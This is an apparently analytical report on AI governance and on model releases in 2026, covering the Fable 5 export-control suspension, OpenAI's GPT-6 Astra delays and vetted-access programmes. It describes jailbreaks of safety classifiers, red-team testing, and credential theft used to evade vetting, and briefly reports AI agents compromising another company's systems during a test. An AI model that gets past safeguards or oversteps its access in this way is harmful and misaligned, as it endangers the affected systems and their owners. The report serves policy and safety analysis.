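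OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet European and Californian rules. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model, but none yet for harmful manipulation. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level unless further measures reduce that risk enough. It also has to record why the risk is acceptable and what might make that judgment out of date, which could include a new universal jailbreak. The section on safety measures doesn't mention jailbreaks, and OpenAI sets no numerical limit on the risk.

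The legal document covers much smaller catastrophes than the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. It counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, while the framework's definition requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This has a limited effect for biology, because the legal document's upper two tiers repeat the framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. A model that could help someone kill 60 people, but not in a way those thresholds describe, would still fall in the lowest tier.

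### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards, publish a report when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

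The law requires a company to disclose its policies and holds it to what it disclosed, but sets no standard for resisting jailbreaks. A developer would comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, but could be fined for falling slightly short of a strict one. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer phrases like "appropriate safeguards" to commitments a court could measure.

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework applies most clearly to the documents companies write to comply with the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI likewise names its governance framework as the one California requires, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. The promises in these better-known policies may therefore have less legal force than readers would assume, although SB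 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A prosecutor could have argued that releasing a dangerous model with easily broken safeguards was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The final law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and it sets no robustness standard either.

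### Federal action and Amodei's proposals

An executive order, such as the one of June 2, 2026, directs federal agencies. It can bind a private developer only where Congress has already given the government that power, so it is poorly suited to imposing a lasting condition on release. The White House's framework for evaluating frontier models might include a standard for safeguards, but the text is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check. Evaluating what a model can do also would not measure how easily someone could jailbreak it.

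In November 2026, Dario Amodei outlined a much stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

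The outside tests and resident evaluators are the useful parts for jailbreaks. The evaluators could see the classifiers, failed attacks and account bans that outsiders now have to guess at. The power to block training is aimed more at what a model might do during development, and the waiting period at how fast AI improves itself. Amodei's outline doesn't include a measure of jailbreak resistance, so a regulator would still have to choose one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. His criticism has some merit, because the leading developers can afford tests and evaluators more easily than small competitors can. Limiting the law to the most capable models would partly address this concern.

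Amodei's proposal would let the government stop a company from training a risky model, although Anthropic no longer promises to stop on its own. The two positions are consistent because a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

### Which standard each text comes nearest to

Suppose that a week before a launch, a tester takes seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for a model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. None of these texts would automatically stop the launch. Anthropic would ask whether its classifiers were still as robust as its first ones. They might well be, since British and American government testers found universal jailbreaks in those too. OpenAI could argue that monitoring would catch a misuser in time. A signatory of the European code would have to defend its safeguards as sufficiently robust if officials asked. In California, the developer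 would have to do whatever its own published framework required.

| Text | What it requires on robustness | Nearest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plan | No worse than its first classifiers | No universal jailbreak after a stated effort, but with no effort stated |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry | Hard to jailbreak reliably and sustainably; for the more dangerous models, even by well-funded teams | Breaking the safeguard costs more than attackers can pay |
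| OpenAI | Optional, if monitoring or access limits are enough | Remaining risk below a limit, but with no figure |
| Google DeepMind | Evidence in a safety case | Remaining risk below a limit, but with no figure |
| Meta (2025) | No separate standard | Remaining risk below a limit, judged by outcome |
| xAI (2025) | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests answered | None closely; it limits a failure rate |
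| EU code | "Sufficiently robust" safeguards | Remaining risk below a limit, with outside review |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Disclosure only | Whichever one the developer adopts |
| Amodei's proposals | Outside testing, with no stated measure | Remaining risk below a limit, if the government sets one |

Most of the texts lean towards a limit on remaining risk, the standard that best fits the argument for holding models back. But if the limit has no number, whether it holds a model back depends on who decides that the risk is acceptable. In nearly every case, that is the company that wants to release the model.

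## Two releases in 2026 that turned on safeguards

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government took the decision about whether to hold the model back away from the company. Two months later, OpenAI held back its own model, GPT-6 Astra. These two cases are the closest thing to a test of the arguments about waiting for better safeguards, although nobody planned them as a test and both are mainly about hacking.

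### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for trusted partners. It expected people to attack the safeguards, and in the month before the launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Anthropic's staff, working with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

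On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

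At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that put both models under export controls. The controls barred every foreign national from using the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone, and Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

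The two sides disagree about what happened in between. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company ever refused to fix anything (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Amodei did argue on the calls that the bypass was narrow, which officials may have taken as a refusal.

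### The reasons the government gave

In his letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials gave journalists other reasons. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Another said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to an unconfirmed report, the government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that nobody explained the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

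These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could repair the jailbreak if that was the problem. But if the problem was the government's computers, no improvement to Fable 5 would have been enough, and the models should have stayed offline until somebody secured those computers.

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that the law applied, because people normally use a model over the internet, without the company exporting anything. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the bureau had acted on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said the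 department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments.

### What the bypass unlocked

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models.

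Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings and that the researchers had obtained the kind of help the model was meant to give defenders. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings didn't look unique to Anthropic's models.

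Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16. As quoted by SC Media, the letter described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The letter is better evidence of how much defenders wanted the model back than of what Amazon had found. Moussouris wrote that professionals were staking their reputations on the view that, "whatever the paper says", weakening their defences wasn't worth it.

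An administration official, however, told Fox Business that the workaround had opened the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that were true, the comparison with weaker models would be irrelevant. But Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, and the government had not even published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account is stronger.

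If it is right, the suspension did almost nothing to stop anyone from repeating what Amazon's researchers did. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday night could have switched to GPT-5.5 or a downloaded copy of Kimi on Saturday morning. The marginal-risk argument is strongest in a case like this, where a substitute is free and just as good for the task.

### The safety margin

Anthropic says somebody could get past strong safeguards and gain so little because of the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

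For Fable 5, Anthropic made this band much wider than in any earlier launch. Users found that the model refused much ordinary security work, and the company accepted their frustration so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. If a technique gets a request only slightly past the boundary, the user receives an answer that the classifier was blocking out of caution. The technique would have to get much further to reach the dangerous requests. Anthropic believes that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, stayed within the margin.

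A rule that counts jailbreaks can therefore penalize a developer for blocking harmless requests. Suppose two developers have the same model, and one blocks only dangerous requests while the other also blocks a thousand kinds of routine work. Testers will probably find more jailbreaks in the second model because it blocks more requests, even though it is at least as safe. The second developer could improve its record by allowing the routine work, since nobody would then need a jailbreak to get it.

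Anthropic has since done something close to this, presumably for the sake of its customers. In the system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, it says that the new safeguards should block the same risky exchanges as before but will let users look for vulnerabilities in source code (Anthropic). Customers now seem able to get much of what Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak to get in June just by asking for it.

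The weakness of the idea is that the developer decides where the margin ends, and therefore which jailbreaks are minor. This matters little when a small, cheap model can reproduce the answer, since anyone can check the developer's decision. But if a jailbreak produced something that no other model could, only the developer and a few testers could judge how serious it was, and the weakness would matter a lot.

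### How Fable 5 came back

On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in a very small fraction the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. Because the figure covers only one technique, we can infer little from it about how well the classifier would block the next technique. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests.

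The repair achieved less than the 99% figure implies, because when the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found able to identify the same vulnerabilities. A user may therefore get much the same help from the weaker model. This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to keep attackers from using abilities that only Fable 5 has, but it is hard to see what danger the government removed by insisting on the repair.

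Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the suspension. We have only Anthropic's word for this, because administration officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

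Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters). Anthropic's promises could prove more useful than the new classifier, since they let people outside the company attack the safeguards before the public can.

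### The standard the government applied

The government didn't publish a standard for the case, so we have to infer one from its actions. A single bypass set off the order, which suggests a standard of no jailbreaks at all, but the government then let Fable 5 return even though Anthropic still expected people to find more. Anthropic warned that applying a no-jailbreak standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. That is probably right, because testers keep finding jailbreaks in every leading model.

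A limit on marginal risk doesn't fit any better. If other models could do everything described in Amazon's report, the bypass added no risk and would get the lowest grade on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards.

Two other explanations fit more of the facts. One is that the government was judging how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access", and the controls ended once Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and promised to cooperate. On this explanation, the developer of a very capable model would have to promptly fix any bypass that officials learn of.

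The other is that the government mainly wanted to control who could use the models. This would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had already removed some of its safeguards and an attacker with access would have less need to jailbreak it. It would also explain why Mythos 5 came back first, to organisations the government had approved, while the better-protected Fable 5 stayed offline.

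Neither explanation includes a standard that a developer could test its model against before launch. The government seems to have applied a capability threshold and then used its discretion. An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the administration first. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". The arrangement affected more than one company. Later in June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to vetted partners.

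The order is easier to defend as an emergency measure. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so a credible report that someone had got past them deserved a fast response. Officials also may not have known on Friday how much more the technique could unlock. But the controls lasted 18 days, and this reasoning supports a suspension only until someone has tried the technique on Fable 5 and a few weaker models, which should take only a few days.

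Defenders also lost access to the model. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts at the National Security Agency were told they would lose Mythos 5. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought targeted access controls could be a legitimate tool but called a restriction this broad "highly questionable" (CyberScoop's *Anthropic disables new models after government calls them a national security concern*). Stamos feared that American companies would conclude their models must not help with defensive research. Moussouris said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the new classifier's false alarms lend her claim some support.

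### Other claims to have jailbroken Fable 5

Like Amazon, the security company 0DIN got past some of the safeguards. It tried jailbreaks it already knew about, and 11 worked on Fable 5 on the model's first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7 (Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum, but the fall from 91 is still a large improvement if the tests were similar. We can't tell from the count how many of the 11 unlocked anything dangerous.

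In June a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. SecurityWeek reports that the company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had beaten the safeguards to get truly dangerous content.

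Two days after Fable 5 returned, a researcher claimed on social media to have jailbroken it again. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) treated this as a rumour, and the claim should carry little weight. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak that month, which is better evidence despite the limits of its tests.

### Three pauses at OpenAI

On August 6, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1 it confirmed the rating and said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks. It released the model on September 3.

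It would be easy to count everything that OpenAI paused that summer as evidence about jailbreaks, but the company had at least three reasons for pausing work:

- After the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents had compromised another company's systems during a test, OpenAI stopped certain frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28.
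- From August 7 it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security controls.
- It delayed parts of the release while it strengthened protection against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.

Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face incident, but the training pause covered some of its training. That pause concerned what models might do unprompted, so it would have been needed even if they resisted jailbreaks perfectly. The second pause was mostly about securing the model inside the company. Only the third resembles a robustness requirement, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of that delay was due to misuse.

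OpenAI also didn't give an original launch date in its announcements. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning, but we can't tell how much earlier OpenAI would otherwise have released it.

The evidence for the Critical rating was much more substantial than anything the public has seen about Fable 5's jailbreak. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, it had an attack that worked on a build without some of the browser's normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

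Astra's results were less dramatic in tests by Irregular, an outside firm. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded against real browsers, phones and cloud databases but never against a fully hardened target. The rating therefore relied largely on OpenAI's own experts, although the UK institute's later tests on a simulated network supported it.

### How well Astra's safeguards held

The jailbreak tests in which Astra refused so many more cyber requests than GPT-5.6 Sol also covered biology, where the change was far greater:

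| Jailbreak tests | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |

These figures describe the model alone, without the classifiers and monitors that protect it in use, so an attacker would do worse against the actual product. They also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI had other AI models write the test prompts and told them to jailbreak its earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. This was sensible, but all the prompts were fixed in advance. In a separate OpenAI test with attackers that adapt over several turns, Astra also did better than earlier models.

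The figures also do not measure what the delay achieved, because some of the new training behind them may have started before anyone knew that Astra might reach the Critical threshold.

The external red-teaming covered more of the system. Four private firms attacked Astra through a special connection that told them which layer had blocked each attempt, information a criminal wouldn't have. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the work. The firms may well have obtained some forbidden answers that didn't meet those criteria. OpenAI's account of these tests omits the hours and budget, so we can't tell from them how much time or money breaking Astra would take.

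OpenAI's own automated attackers, which could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI says it added mitigations. One part of the search used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips just to run Astra. The company found weaknesses that four outside firms had apparently missed, which is a good argument for giving outside testers the same access.

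Astra's stronger safeguards made it refuse more legitimate requests as well as more harmful ones. The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI had warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

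OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. It also worries about people who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. It gives no numerical estimates of these remaining risks. Its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient after reading an internal report. The public version is a summary that omits details that might help attackers. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

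Testers can still get past the safeguards of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Gray Swan's November figure for chemical weapons showed.

### Comparing the two delays

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Commerce Department, over Anthropic's objections | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its own safety group |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Main public evidence | Anthropic's account of Amazon's report | OpenAI's tests of the model and its safeguards |
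| Length | 18 days under export controls | "Several weeks", partly for other reasons |
| What changed | A classifier for one technique, more false alarms, earlier access for government testers | Stronger refusals, closer monitoring of risky accounts, limits on advanced cyber work |

Astra's case is a stronger argument for holding a model back than the Fable 5 order. OpenAI delayed Astra before anyone depended on it, worked on many kinds of attack at once, and still released it within a month of the first warning. The Fable 5 order interrupted a product people had already begun to use and led to a fix for one bypass. If officials wanted a say, they should have exercised it during the tests before June 9.

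But companies should not make these decisions alone. OpenAI's process went smoothly partly because nobody outside the company could overrule it. If its leaders had wanted to launch with weaker safeguards, they could have called those sufficient too, and the public would have had the same sort of summary to go on. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It objected to how the government did so in June.

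Both companies returned to the market within weeks, so opponents of holding models back can't say that every delay is ruinous. But supporters can't assume that a delay makes a model much safer, because the Fable 5 suspension changed little that would hinder a capable attacker.

Two cases are also too few to support a firm conclusion, and politics complicates these two. The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months and had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the order, and the government's request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 is some evidence that he was right. Even so, we can't know whether a company on better terms with the White House would have received the same letter.

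We also can't tell whether either delay prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what criminals would have done with Fable 5 in the second half of June, or with a version of Astra released in August with weaker safeguards. Both delays were short, so we can't use them to judge the most divisive case, in which a developer can't make the safeguards good enough and has to hold the model back for a year or more while rivals catch up.

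## Restricting who can use dangerous capabilities

A developer that can't make its safeguards good enough can still release most of a model's abilities to everyone and reserve the dangerous ones for people it has vetted. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell prefer to limit the damage from misuse or punish the people responsible, because cutting off an ability usually takes it from honest users too. But they think restricting an ability is justified when the harm would be severe, other measures work poorly on their own, and the developer can target the restriction narrowly, which is the aim of vetting.

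### How a developer vets its users

Anthropic has published unusually detailed admission rules for security work in its *Cyber Verification Program*. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their work. Anyone who wants to test systems by breaking into them also has to prove competence. An established testing firm can cite an industry accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw, and a company's own team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

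Applicants also have to attest that they protect their accounts. Anthropic then assigns one of three tiers:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
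| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Extra checks | – | Background checks, company-controlled devices | The same, plus a joint review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Approved users get a Mythos, Opus or Sonnet model whose cyber classifiers block less. Some uses, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier. The biology safeguards don't change, so someone who steals a security tester's account gets no extra help with pathogens.

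Everyone else uses a general version such as Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Passing blocked requests to a weaker model protects people only if that model lacks the dangerous ability, and Anthropic keeps replacing that model with a better one. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. It therefore has to test each replacement as carefully as the block.

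OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, grew out of an earlier one called Trusted Access for Cyber. It has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and adults can apply for it as individuals. Red, the higher tier, covers advanced security tests and is open only to organisations. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access, and members may not resell their access or build it into products for their customers.

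### Project Glasswing

The largest published example began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

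In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of these partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. A week later Anthropic offered members an upgrade to Mythos 5 and released Fable 5 to the public.

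In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its verification programme and moved the existing members into the Specialized tier. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large.

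### Exemptions for biologists

In biology, Anthropic started by blocking nearly everything and introduced vetting later. In August, it narrowed the block by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asking experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retraining the classifier. After that, students asking about cells and patients asking about test results needed no exemption. A better classifier means a company has to vet fewer people, which matters because checking thousands of scientists is slow and the students among them may have no credentials to show.

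Professional researchers still needed another way to get access. In August Anthropic was limiting biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government. It had enrolled the first participants. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals Mythos models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar exemption for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before admitting them.

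An institution's controls are probably better evidence than a researcher's stated purpose, since a person planning harm can convincingly describe a vaccine project. A biosafety officer and locked freezers at least make it harder for one member of a laboratory to work unnoticed.

### Whether vetting keeps attackers out

The argument for vetting begins with the small number of people who would have access. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 members filled all 25 places in its tier, that would be about 5,000 people. If one person in 10,000 would misuse the model, there would be about 10,000 misusers among 100 million members of the public, but an expected 0.5 among the 5,000, with a 39% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Vetting should lower the risk further, as long as it excludes a larger share of dangerous applicants than of harmless ones.

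That is an enormous reduction, but 39% isn't negligible when one misuser could do catastrophic harm. Insiders are also better placed to do harm than most members of the public. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. He would presumably have passed a check on his employer and qualifications. If people with training gain the most from AI help in biology, as some of the evidence suggests, an exemption for trained biologists gives the model to those who could do the most with it.

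Attackers can also get around access restrictions by stealing accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, and that these cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Companies in the verification programme must replace their access keys at least every seven days. But a model can break into a network within hours, so an attacker could still use a stolen key before it is replaced. From December 15 Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys in the Defense tier and will require phishing-resistant login.

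OpenAI made a similar change in September. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members have to log in with a physical device or lose their special access. A thief then can't get in with just a password. These measures don't stop a member who lends the account to a friend, or an intruder who controls a computer where the member has already logged in.

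The vetting may be weaker than the list of requirements suggests. Applicants attest to many of the security controls themselves. A small testing firm without accreditation can qualify for the Red Team tier with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and one redacted contract, report or client reference. Few petty criminals would go to that trouble, but a government could easily set up such a firm, or recruit somebody at a real one.

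Governments do try to get around the checks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes people with covert accounts who used American proxy servers to hide their location while trying to engineer deadlier viruses. The case shows that some of the people whom vetting has to exclude have the means to fake an identity. It doesn't show that Anthropic's vetting fails, because hiding a location is easier than passing an identity check. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI relies on other safeguards as well.

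The second part of the argument is that a company can trace misuse to a named person. This should deter a security professional with a career to lose, and it lets the company cut off that person's whole organisation. It does little to deter a foreign intelligence officer. Tracing also depends on records. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it keep them, but organisations that already have an exemption can use the programme for internal work without records.

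So the first premise holds well for amateurs and ordinary criminals, who make up most of the people who might misuse a model, but it is much weaker for states and insiders.

### What defenders do with a head start

Vetted access can also protect people by letting defenders use a new ability before attackers have it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

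Fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. The 129,000 vulnerabilities average about 640 for each of the 200 members, and someone has to confirm every one, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Anthropic already called this work the bottleneck in June, and Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* quotes experts who still did in October. ITPro reports that OpenAI has said much the same: "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone."

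The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of what the head start achieved. We would also need to know how many of those flaws users had patched by the time attackers could find them, and how many of the rest attackers would have found. The second number is especially hard to estimate, since software contains many flaws that nobody exploits.

Both companies have started paying to fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. Members use Mythos to write patches and to check new code before release, and OpenAI has signed up security firms to help with fixes. This is probably the best use of the remaining time, but patches still have to be installed, and a hospital may be unwilling to switch off a scanner for an afternoon to update it.

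How long defenders keep their lead depends on both rivals and the developer's own plans. In the 2026 estimates, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, which fits the early part of Anthropic's forecast. But Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on June 9, only two months after Glasswing began. After that, defenders kept their advantage only as long as Fable 5's safeguards held.

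A week before that launch, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet. The most likely explanation is that it couldn't build safeguards that were both strong and precise, so it accepted Fable 5's wide safety margin.

The head-start premise is persuasive for large organisations that maintain widely used software and can repair it quickly, but less so for the many smaller ones that only install other people's fixes.

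### Who gets in, and who decides

Giving some defenders early access puts others at a disadvantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that security firms now compete on which models they can use as well as on talent and data. A small firm may lose customers to a rival whose only advantage is approval from Anthropic or OpenAI. Independent researchers, who find many important flaws, can't get higher-tier access at either company.

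Foreign users have stronger grounds for complaint. Until October, Mythos 5.1 was open only to certain verified American organisations, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of that month's changes. Others can now apply through the three tiers, but US officials still help review applications for the highest one. A European company that tests its own country's power grid may therefore need US government approval, which could be refused for reasons unrelated to safety. That worry is reasonable, because the export controls of June 2026 barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 altogether.

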